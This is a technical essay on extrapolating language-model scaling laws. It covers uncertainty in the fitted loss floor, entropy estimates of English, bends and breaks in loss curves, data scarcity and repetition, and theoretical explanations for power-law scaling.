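Barkeshli and colleagues explain that subtracting the floor, E, from every loss and drawing a straight line through the remainder requires an extremely accurate value of E, which usually isn't available until someone has fitted the full curve. This is because the estimates of the exponent and the floor depend on each other. Errors in the floor also matter more towards the large-scale end of the curve, where the forecast begins. For a run 1.4 nats above the floor, an error of 0.1 nats in the floor changes the excess loss by 7%. For the Chinchilla model, which is 0.24 nats above the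 floor, the same error changes it by about 40%.

So researchers fit both together, and all the information about the floor comes from how much the curve bends over the measured range, which can be very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level transformers of six widths, each with 13 amounts of data, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results three times. The typical error was 0.0193 bits per byte with the floor fixed at 0.593 bits per byte, 0.0200 with the floor fixed at 0.638, and 0.0191 with the floor free to take any value up to 1.5. When they left out one width at a time and predicted its losses, the fit with a free floor was no more accurate than the fits with fixed floors. In a related fit to a subset of widths and data amounts, raising the floor from 0.593 to 0.638 raised the exponent for model size from 0.187 to 0.199.

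They also tested which floors would fit a larger collection of models, using 28 sets from five families, scored on web pages from an August 2026 crawl that the models were unlikely to have seen. At each candidate floor they refitted the rest of the loss formula, and they kept every candidate whose squared error was no more than about 26% above the minimum. The best floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and the ones they kept ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, another large open model, had already reached a loss of 0.334 on these pages, so they capped the range there.

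At 4.7 bytes per token, the shortened range runs from about 1.22 to 1.57 nats per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat it as a sensitivity test, not a true confidence interval. Even so, the range is a poor basis for a target defined to the nearest 0.0045 nats, because it is nearly eighty times as wide as that increment.

Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network that predicts loss from model size and data. On held-out Chinchilla runs, this roughly halved the squared error. The network has no floor to estimate, but it is useful mainly between the measured points. To get a compute-optimal curve that extends beyond those points, they fit a power law with a floor to the network's predictions, so they still have to estimate the floor.

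### Measuring the text instead

People tried to measure the entropy of English long before anyone trained a large language model. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a game in which a person reads part of a passage and guesses the next symbol, one of 26 letters or a space, until they get it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each symbol took.

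A perfect copy of the guesser could reconstruct the passage from these numbers alone, so the numbers contain all the information in the text. If q_i is the fraction of letters that took i guesses, the entropy H per letter satisfies

Σ i·(q_i − q_(i+1))·log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i·log₂ q_i

With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser, who always names the letters in order of their true probability. The bounds are far apart partly because a guess shows which letter a person considers most likely, but not how much more likely they consider it than the next one.

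Thomas Cover and Roger King dealt with this by having people bet. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), a subject spreads their capital over the 27 symbols and wins at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who stakes a fraction q of their money on the symbol that comes up multiplies their capital by 27q. If they start with one unit and have S_n after n symbols, the estimate is

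H_n = log₂ 27 − (1/n)·log₂ S_n

Substituting the winnings gives H_n as the average of −log₂ q over the text. This is a language model's loss, in bits instead of nats, with a person supplying the probabilities. A gambler who doesn't know the true probabilities wins less than an ideal one, so over a long text the estimate is an upper bound on the entropy. Cover and King got about 1.3 bits per symbol, which agrees with the upper end of Shannon's range.

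Models have now reached figures well below the gamblers', though on different text. The table gives all the estimates in bits per character or byte, which are nearly the same for plain English.

| Source of the estimate | Text | Context | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | printed English, 27 symbols | 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King's gamblers | printed English, 27 symbols | preceding text | about 1.3 |
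| Kimi-K2-Base, measured | FineWeb-Edu | 512 bytes | 0.638 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, extrapolated | FineWeb-Edu | 512 bytes | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, measured | web pages from August 2026 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.481 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, extrapolated | web pages from August 2026 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) |

The lowest measured loss, 0.481, is below Shannon's lower bound. The two are consistent because the model had far more context than the 100 letters Shannon used and was predicting different text.

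On FineWeb-Edu, the extrapolated floor is 0.044 bits per byte below the best measured loss. That is about 0.14 nats per token, more than thirty times the distance in the worked example. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got the 0.593 figure by extrapolating the losses of public models, so it isn't independent evidence about the text and has the same weaknesses as every other fitted floor.

A measured loss is better evidence, but it gives only an upper bound on the entropy. If a model reaches some loss on text it has never seen, the entropy can't be higher than that loss, apart from sampling error, but it could be much lower. The estimates from gamblers and language models are all upper bounds, and the only lower bound in the table assumes that people guess ideally.

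A model's loss on text it has seen before doesn't give an upper bound on the floor, because a model that has memorised a passage can predict it better than the true probabilities would allow. This may have affected a comparison in which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fixed the floor of C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, at 0.4365 nats per byte. Two models had losses below that floor: GLM-4.5-Base at 0.417 and DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.430. Either these models had memorised some of the pages or the assumed floor was too high, and we can't tell which from the losses alone. In their main analysis of C4, the researchers fitted the floor again and capped it at the lowest measured loss.

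### A floor where none should exist

A sparse autoencoder is a network used to interpret another model. It is trained to encode the other model's internal activations with a few active units out of a very large set, then reconstruct the activations from those units. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained these networks at OpenAI, with up to 16 million units, on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They measured the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

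Gao and colleagues expected an autoencoder's reconstruction error to have no floor. A language model's loss has one because text is partly unpredictable, but an autoencoder is given the input it has to reproduce. With unlimited units, it could reconstruct any input perfectly, even with one unit active at a time. Yet including a floor substantially improved the fits of error against both compute and the number of units. The formula they fitted to the GPT-4 results has a floor of about 0.20 with 32 active units and 0.18 with 128, although the true limit is zero in both cases.

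They don't claim to understand this fully, but they hypothesize that the activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on the less structured ones shrinks more slowly as the autoencoder grows. To see how slow this could get, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise. The exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. With ten thousand times as many units, an exponent of 0.26 removes 91% of the error, while an exponent of 0.04 removes only 31%. If the error is a mixture of the two, most of the slow part could easily end up in the fit's constant term.

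Language-model loss could contain something similar, since models might learn rare facts or subtle long-range patterns far more slowly with scale than they learn grammar. (Whether loss is a mixture of power laws is a theoretical question.) The Chinchilla runs would reveal little of this. In an invented example, one component of the loss has a compute exponent of 0.02 and contributes 0.100 nats at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the top of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed budgets. At the bottom of their range it would contribute 0.113 nats. The difference of 0.013 nats is smaller than the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between random seeds, so a fit would probably count nearly all of this component as floor. At 10³⁵ FLOP the component would still contribute 0.054 nats, twelve times the excess loss allowed in the worked example.

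The autoencoder result shows that a fitted floor may not be real even when the fit is much worse without one, though it can't show that this happens in language models.

### Why the value changes from one project to another

Even a perfect estimate of the floor would apply only to one tokenizer, one kind of text and one length of context.

The tokenizer matters because the floor is an average per token. An ideal predictor's total surprise over a document doesn't depend on how the document is split into tokens, so longer tokens each carry more of it. On Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' recent web pages, a Pythia token covers 4.70 bytes on average and a Delphi token covers 4.92, because Delphi has a vocabulary more than twice as large. Their best floor of 0.317 nats per byte then becomes 1.49 nats per Pythia token and 1.56 per Delphi token, a difference of 0.07 nats that comes entirely from the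 tokenizers.

This does no harm if a forecaster uses one tokenizer throughout. Longer tokens each give a judge more evidence, but the text contains fewer of them. Taking the floor from one tokenizer and the losses from another would be a mistake, and an easy one to miss because all the numbers look plausible.

The choice of text makes a bigger difference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored several large models on both C4 and the recent pages, which they had cleaned in a similar way. Every model's loss was lower on the recent pages, by 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte. For Qwen2.5-72B the difference is about 0.4 nats per token, three times the gap between the two Chinchilla floors. Since every model's loss shifted in the same direction, the floor probably shifted too. Both samples are English prose from the web, so a mixture with a larger share of code, or a target such as scientific papers, could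 differ by more.

Barkeshli and colleagues generated artificial corpora from simple language models and compared their floors with that of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of real web pages. The floor was 5.40 nats when each token depended only on the one before it, 4.04 for text from a one-layer transformer, 3.81 for text from a two-layer transformer, and 3.18 for FineWeb-Edu. Real text has more structure for a model to use, so less of it is unpredictable.

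Context lowers the floor because additional information can't make an ideal predictor more uncertain on average. In Shannon's work, entropy falls from about 4 bits per letter, given only the frequencies of single letters, to at most 1.3 given 100 letters of context. The first tokens of a passage are the hardest to predict, so the floor also depends on whether they are scored. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start scoring only after giving each public model the first 64 tokens of a passage.

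A forecast about whole scientific papers therefore needs a lower floor than runs with shorter contexts would give.

### How an error in the floor moves the forecast

The table shows how the assumed floor affects the compute estimate. Each curve is fitted through the losses that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants predict at the smallest and largest of their fixed compute budgets, 3.09 nats at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.23 nats at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each floor, the table lists the curve's exponent and the compute at which the curve comes within 0.0045 nats of that floor. The third column shows how far the curve departs from the original one at the logarithmic midpoint of the compute range.

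| Assumed floor (nats) | Exponent | Shift at mid-range (nats) | Compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 0.137 | +0.010 | 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 1.69 | 0.154 | 0 | 1.1 × 10³⁵ |
| 1.79 | 0.175 | −0.013 | 8 × 10³² |
| 1.82 | 0.182 | −0.018 | 2 × 10³² |

Setting the floor too high makes the target seem closer than it is. The measured runs seem to have less excess loss, and fitting them requires a larger exponent, so that excess seems to shrink faster. Setting the floor too low has the opposite effect. In this example, an error of 0.1 nats in either direction changes the estimate by about two orders of magnitude.

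All of these curves differ from the original by less than the 0.02 nats of seed variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. Hoffmann and colleagues had many runs, which average out some of that noise, so their data constrain the floor better than two points would. But the refit still moved the floor by 0.13 nats. With all five constants from Barkeshli and colleagues' refit, the compute requirement is about 3 × 10³² FLOP, which is between 100 and 1,000 times less than the original estimate and close to the last row of the table.

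The direction of the effect would reverse if a forecaster aimed at a fixed loss instead of a fixed distance from the floor. A run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would reach a target of 1.6945 nats on the curve with a floor of 1.59, but no run would reach it on the curves with floors of 1.79 and 1.82. Barnett and Besiroglu's target moves with the floor because they define it by how closely a model matches human text.

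These calculations change the curve's floor and the entropy of the text together, so the two stay equal. A difference between them has a larger effect. If a short context or a limit of the architecture makes the curve level off 0.002 nats above the entropy, the model must come within 0.0025 nats of the floor instead of 0.0045, which raises the compute requirement about fiftyfold. If the difference were as large as the gap between the two Chinchilla floors, the curve might level off at 1.82 while the entropy of the text was 1.69. A model within 0.0045 nats of that curve's floor would then appear to have a k-performance of 21,000 tokens, but the judge in the worked example would identify it after about 700.

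## Bends and breaks that have been observed

The worked example assumes that excess loss keeps falling with the same exponent until it reaches the target. A bend is a change in the exponent as scale grows, and a sharp bend is a break. Even a modest bend would change the forecast greatly. On the original Chinchilla curve, the excess loss is 0.11 nats at 10²⁶ FLOP and must fall to 0.0045 to reach the target. If the exponent dropped from 0.154 to 0.104 at that point, reaching the target would require more than 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁵.

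Researchers have found bends in several fitted curves. Some came from faults in the training recipe and disappeared once someone fixed the fault. Others came from the data, usually from having too little of it, and better tuning doesn't remove those. Developers will presumably fix a bad recipe if they notice it, so bends caused by the data are the bigger threat to a long extrapolation.

### Kaplan's model sizes

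The best-known failure concerned model size rather than loss. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann's of roughly 0.5 lead to model sizes that differ by a factor of more than 300 over the eleven orders of magnitude between Chinchilla and the worked example.

The gap was already large at Chinchilla's own budget. Kaplan's team first got an exponent of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for the effects of their batch size. The unadjusted fit was

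N = 1.6 × 10⁹ · (C/(8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.88

At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 3.7 trillion parameters, 53 times as many as Chinchilla, and leaves enough compute for only 26 billion training tokens. According to the Chinchilla law, such a model would have an excess loss of 0.52 nats instead of 0.24. A well-proportioned run could reach an excess loss of 0.52 nats with less than 1% of the compute.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They estimated the best model size for each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and fitted a power law to the results. The table shows how the exponent changed with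 each correction. The last column gives the range of token-to-parameter ratios among the best models on RefinedWeb, one of the two collections.

| Recipe, with corrections added in turn | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
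| Learning rate decayed to suit each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when they counted compute. In Porian's models, the omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest model and about 90% for the smallest.

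Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. This was often longer than the ideal training run for a small model, so small models had to be trained past that ideal length to finish warm-up. As a result, the best results at low budgets came from tiny models trained on a lot of data. Once budgets were large enough that the warm-up length no longer mattered, the best model size seemed to grow very fast.

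The batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates, was also the same for every model. It was about 524,000 tokens, so the small models got only a few hundred updates in a compute-optimal run. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size. They also had to tune β₂, a setting in the AdamW optimizer that controls how long it averages over past gradients.

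Hoffmann's team had instead suspected that Kaplan's team hadn't matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final recipe in the table reaches about 0.5 with no decay.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla law and derived roughly the exponent that Kaplan's team had found. Kaplan's parameter counts excluded embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. In the Chinchilla model family, embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a very large one. Leaving them out bends the relationship between compute and the best model size. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the exponent is about 0.76 for extremely small models and rises slightly before falling to 0.51 for large ones. Simulated models covering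 Kaplan's range of sizes gave 0.78, or 0.74 with the original constants. Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

Pearce and Song's explanation relies on little more than the parameter count, while Porian and colleagues' also relies on the warm-up and the optimizer settings. The explanations may differ partly because Pearce and Song were trying to explain 0.73, Kaplan's exponent after adjustment for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88. In both cases, the error came from the small end of the range, and both teams ended up near Hoffmann's exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that Hoffmann's advice on splitting compute holds under various changes to the analysis.

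The quality of the fit would not have revealed the problem. Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's law had an exponent that was wrong by about 0.34, yet it explained 99.8% of the variation on one collection and 99.9% on the other, slightly more than the corrected version did.

### Settings that must change with scale

These faults affected the loss curve too. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer lowered the loss substantially at small scale but only slightly at larger scale. Without these corrections, the small runs have a higher loss than they should, which makes the curve too steep and an extrapolation from it too optimistic. Decaying the learning rate lowered the loss at both small and large scale, so it shifted the curve down more than it changed the slope.

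After tuning, the best losses were fairly consistent with a power law with a floor, although some extra curvature remained.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) provides a rough measure of how much a poor training recipe can harm a forecast. Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla law to several published sets of runs, leaving out the 10% of each set with the most compute, and then predicted the losses of the omitted runs. The typical error was 2.3% on Hoffmann's runs and about 10% on the runs that Porian and colleagues had trained with a Kaplan-style learning-rate schedule. The sets differ in other ways, including their range of compute, so the recipe may not explain the whole difference.

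Other faults show up only in large models. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can make a wide one unstable. The loss curve then flattens or training collapses, which could look like a limit of scaling until someone finds the cause. Some bugs leak a little information about later tokens into the prediction of earlier ones. A small model may be unable to use the leak, while a large one learns to rely on it and then fails when it has to generate text.

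The usual remedy is a rule for changing the training settings as the model grows. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size on models with 5 to 108 million parameters and fitted a power law to each setting. They checked the results at 220 million parameters and used the rules for models of up to 901 million. The search used about as much compute as the runs for the scaling law itself.

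These rules are extrapolations too. The model in the worked example has 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters, over six orders of magnitude more than the largest model Porian and colleagues trained. Someone would have to choose its learning rate without being able to try several.

This also makes it hard to tell whether a bend comes from a bad training recipe or a real change in the curve. Developers can check by tuning the large runs again and seeing whether the bend disappears. They can afford to do this for models below a billion parameters, but not for a model they can train only once.

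### Running out of fresh text

The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new, and the worked example needs 4.6 × 10¹⁸ of them. With the refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would use 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens. On the refitted curve, however, a run would reach the target with only 3 × 10³² FLOP and about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected the English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed near-duplicates from the 15 trillion tokens, leaving 3.7 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. The original worked example needs about 15,000 times that stock, far more than even Epoch AI's upper estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens for all media in 2030.

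Developers can show a model the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023 and replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−R/r))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" models the value of repeated text as equivalent to U + Ur(1 − e^(−R/r)) fresh tokens, where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and r is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over a dataset are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, so the first few repetitions are nearly as useful as new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

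The table applies this formula to the three stocks. The third column assumes Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and gives the compute at which an optimal run would be on its fourth pass, about where the returns begin to fall noticeably. The last two columns give the excess loss that would remain after unlimited repetition, even for a model with unlimited parameters. The worked example allows 0.0045 nats in total.

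| Stock of data | Distinct tokens | Compute at four passes (FLOP) | Remaining excess, original constants (nats) | Remaining excess, refitted constants (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Common Crawl, without duplicates | 3.7 × 10¹² | 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Public human text | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| All media by 2030, upper estimate | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10³³ | 0.005 | 0.0008 |

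With the original constants, none of the three data stocks is large enough at any compute budget. Unlimited training on all public human text would bring a model to about the loss required to imitate a single average paper. With the refitted constants, the largest stock leaves plenty of room for the loss due to finite model size, but the stock of text leaves almost none. Relying on the largest stock assumes that a token of video improves the prediction of text as much as a token of text does, which seems unlikely.

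These figures are only as reliable as the repetition formula, which comes from runs on less than a trillion tokens. The formula has done poorly in two later tests on Muennighoff's own runs. When Bryant and Liu left out the runs with the most compute, its typical error was 8.3%, not much better than the 9.3% of the plain Chinchilla law. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) found that its error was 6.2% on the runs they held out, compared with 0.8% for their own, much more elaborate formula.

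Bryant and Liu's alternative separates D, the number of distinct examples, from T, the total number that the model sees, repeats included:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The first two terms of h play the same role as the two terms of the Chinchilla law. The last term represents overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns. This term grows with model size and shrinks with the number of distinct examples, and further training doesn't affect it. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

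In this formula, a fixed dataset has a best model size. Enlarging the model beyond that point raises the lowest loss it can reach, even with unlimited compute. In Bryant and Liu's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters for the full 60,000 images.

They tested the formula on four experiments of their own and five published sets of language-model runs. They ran two tests on each, one holding out the most compute-intensive runs and one holding out the runs with the largest datasets. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the best competitor's error was typically 1.5 times as large. On their own experiments, which all involved many passes over the data, the Chinchilla law's predictions for the most compute-intensive runs were off by 17% to 39%. The law was not meant for runs that repeat data this much, but people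 apply it to such runs when they use it to forecast training that would require more text than exists.

### Better text, repeated more often

Developers prefer high-quality text, and they can run short of it long before they run out of text altogether. To study this kind of shortage, Liu and colleagues scored every document in their corpus for quality in *InfoLaw* and divided the corpus into six bands. They built training sets that favoured the better bands to different degrees. The most selective set took 80% of its tokens from the best 5% of the documents, which meant using each of those documents about 16 times.

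They compared two 850-million-parameter models, one trained on this mixture and one on a mixture that repeated the best documents about ten times. The models' losses were similar early in training, but the model with more repetition then improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

Liu and colleagues fitted an ordinary power law to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and extended it to 7 billion. The larger models did worse than the law predicted, and the gap widened with compute, even though each mixture repeated its best documents equally often at every model size. Repetition stayed constant because the researchers had scaled the source corpus along with the training set.

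InfoLaw replaces compute with an estimate of how much information a model has taken in:

I = Σ f_d · M_d · log K · (1 − e^(−λ·R_d/log K))

The sum runs over the quality bands. M_d is the number of distinct tokens from band d, R_d is how often the training set uses each of them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The density f_d falls by about 60% from each band to the next. The rate λ, which grows with the logarithm of model size, determines how quickly repeated text stops being useful. The loss then follows a pure power law, L = 3.74·I^(−0.044).

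Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to 27 small runs. Its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96% on new mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens. These errors are small, but the losses vary little. Between the largest fitted model and the 7-billion-parameter one, compute grows about 23-fold and the formula predicts a fall in loss of only about 6%. The "loss" here is an average perplexity over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, so the size of the bend doesn't apply to loss measured in nats on ordinary text.

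The best mixture also changes with scale. With 500 billion source tokens available, InfoLaw recommends drawing 76% of the training tokens from the top quality band for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, but 40% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion. A developer who chose a mixture in small experiments and kept it for the large run would therefore get a worse result than necessary. Changing the mixture would repair some of the damage, much as changing the learning rate does, but it requires using more lower-quality text, which eventually runs out too.

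### The bottom of the curve

Loss curves also bend at very small scale, where models predict little better than chance. Assigning equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4 nats, and training should only lower it. But the Chinchilla law's compute-optimal curve reaches 10.4 nats at about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP and keeps rising at lower compute.

That is only five orders of magnitude below the smallest of Hoffmann's fixed budgets. Kaplan's compute law, which comes from experiments that included much smaller models, gives about 5.5 nats at the same compute. The two projects used different text, but that probably explains at most a small part of the five-nat difference. The Chinchilla law fits well over the 2.7 orders of magnitude it was measured on, but it fails badly when extended five orders downward, where checking takes little compute. The worked example extends it thirteen orders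 upward.

On some tasks, performance stays at the level of guessing for much longer. In the sparse parity task, a network receives a string of 40 bits and must predict whether four particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones. The input doesn't identify those four bits. The network's loss doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, then falls.

As a model grows to the point where it can just fit its training set, noise included, its loss on new data can rise, then fall again as the model grows further. This is called double descent, and Nakkiran and colleagues documented it in several kinds of network, including transformers trained to translate. It shouldn't happen to a model that sees each token once, because such a model has no fixed set of examples to memorise, but heavy repetition of the data could cause it. Bryant and Liu's formula can't represent double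 descent, because in that formula a model that keeps growing on a fixed dataset ends up no better than one that has learned nothing, instead of recovering.

### Formulas with bends built in

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can bend as often as the data require. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the scale, y is the loss or some other measure of performance, and a is the limit that y approaches. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), so its factor becomes (x/d)^(−c₁) and the exponent is c₀ + c₁. A smaller f makes the bend sharper, since the exponent makes 80% of its change over about 1.9·f orders of magnitude in x. A negative c₁ flattens the curve, and a sufficiently negative one turns it upwards,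 as in double descent. Each additional bend requires another bracketed factor with three more constants.

A formula with enough bends can match any smooth curve, so a close fit doesn't show that the formula is right. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared their formula with four simpler ones on how well each predicted results at larger scales. Theirs was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the runners-up were most accurate on 14% and 10%, respectively. One of their examples extrapolates more than 100,000 times beyond the fitted data.

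For language-model loss, which the compute forecasts use, the formula with bends had only a small advantage over an ordinary power law with a floor. The comparison covered five model sizes and measured scale by the amount of training data. The formula with bends was the most accurate for three of the five, and its errors ranged from 0.04% to 0.10%, compared with 0.03% to 0.17% for the power law with a floor. A power law without a floor had much larger errors, up to 1.7%. Within the range tested, the loss therefore had a floor and hardly any other bend. The formula with bends improved accuracy much more on translation and on tasks measured by error rate.

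*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, by some of the same researchers, extends the idea to several variables at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. Its formula is built from the same kind of bent power law, but replaces x with a product of several variables, each raised to its own power. Changing one variable can therefore move the point at which the curve for another bends. The formula adds a separate term for each resource that can limit performance, and others for overfitting and badly chosen settings.

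It creates plateaus by combining a quantity Q with a limit a as (1/Q + 1/a)^(−1), which is close to Q when Q is small and levels off at a when Q is large. Bryant and Liu's h/(1 + h) is the same formula with Q = h and a = 1.

Caballero and colleagues compared their unified formula with the existing laws and with three simplified versions of itself. The unified formula predicted held-out runs best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks, though there were only nine language tasks. On Hoffmann's own training runs, its error in loss was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla law. At a loss of 2.2 nats, these errors are about 0.008 and 0.04 nats, both larger than the 0.0045 nats on which the worked example depends.

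The simplified versions can match any smooth curve as well as the full formula can, but they usually extrapolated less accurately. The full formula's advantage comes from the structure it imposes on the curve. That structure is based on known kinds of bend, so it may not suit a new kind.

Both papers also looked for the point at which prediction becomes impossible. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than a thousand runs at each dataset size. Performance started improving much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fitted data included some runs with at least 720 examples. They then replaced the experiment with a noiseless simulation and still needed data up to about 415 examples. They concluded that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the data, there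 is currently no way to extrapolate past it. The 2026 paper ran a similar test with sparse parity and several variables, and found that the fitted runs have to come close to each bend.

Under this formula, a bend may barely affect the loss at much smaller amounts of compute. In the example from the start of this section, the exponent drops by 0.05 at 10²⁶ FLOP. If f is 1, most of that change happens within about two orders of magnitude. The bend then raises the loss by less than a millionth of a nat at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the top of Hoffmann's fixed budgets. No experiment could detect that increase, yet the bend adds more than four orders of magnitude to the compute requirement.

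A very gradual bend affects the measured losses more. With f at 4, the bend spans more than seven orders of magnitude and raises the loss by about 0.008 nats at the top of Hoffmann's budgets and 0.004 at the bottom. Both increases are well below the variation between random seeds, and slightly different values for the floor and the exponent would account for most of the difference.

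## Why power laws appear and whether they should continue

A bend far enough beyond the measured runs has no visible effect on them, so no fit can rule one out. A theory of why excess loss falls as a power of scale might, because researchers could use it to work out what conditions the power law depends on, and then ask whether those conditions will still hold at 10³⁵ FLOP.

For some power laws in physics, the derivation shows where the law stops holding. In 1851 George Stokes derived that the drag on a small sphere moving slowly through a liquid is proportional to its speed, a power law with an exponent of 1. He left the liquid's inertia out of the equations of motion, which is safe only when the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, is small. The next term in the calculation adds about 2% to the drag at a Reynolds number of 0.1 and 19% at 1. At much higher values, drag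 grows roughly as the square of speed. An experimenter who had only timed slow spheres could have fitted the same exponent of 1, but those measurements would not have shown where it stops working.

Anyone who extends a loss curve relies on an observed pattern. Several theories offer possible explanations for it, but they differ on what the power law depends on.

### Sampling noise

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways that more data or a larger model can reduce the loss. In the variance-limited regime, one resource is fixed and the other is already plentiful, so the remaining error is mostly random and averages out. In the resolution-limited regime, the scarce resource determines how fine a pattern the model can capture.

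The random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues studied provide a simple example of the variance-limited regime. For a predictor that counts moves, they derived an excess loss of B/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. B is about half the number of independent probabilities the predictor must estimate. Their graph of 8,192 nodes has about 98,000 of these, so the excess is roughly 49,000/D nats once the predictor has seen every move many times. This power law continues for as long as there is more data.

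Language models are far from this regime because almost every long context in real text is unique, so there are no repeats to count. Their exponents are also far below 1. But a model of fixed size should approach this regime with enough data, and the two standard formulas give different exponents in that limit. Kaplan et al. designed their joint formula for N and D to expand in powers of 1/D, which gives an exponent of 1. In the Chinchilla law, the exponent stays at 0.28 regardless of the amount of data.

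The Chinchilla runs are inconclusive. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the exponent for data mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. It varied considerably with model size, which the Chinchilla law doesn't allow, but it was far below the value of 1 expected in the variance-limited regime. A compute-optimal run increases model size and data together and may never enter that regime, so the resolution-limited exponent matters more for a long forecast.

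### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived that exponent from geometry. Suppose that realistic inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions (a manifold) inside the much larger space of possible inputs. A model with N parameters divides this surface into a number of regions proportional to N, so the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the model fits a flat piece to a smooth function in each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as the fourth power of the width:

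L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

This would explain why exponents are small, since high-dimensional data need many regions. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, the dimension d would be about 12. Kaplan's 0.076 would make it 53, but that exponent comes from a fit without a floor, so it probably understates how fast the excess loss falls.

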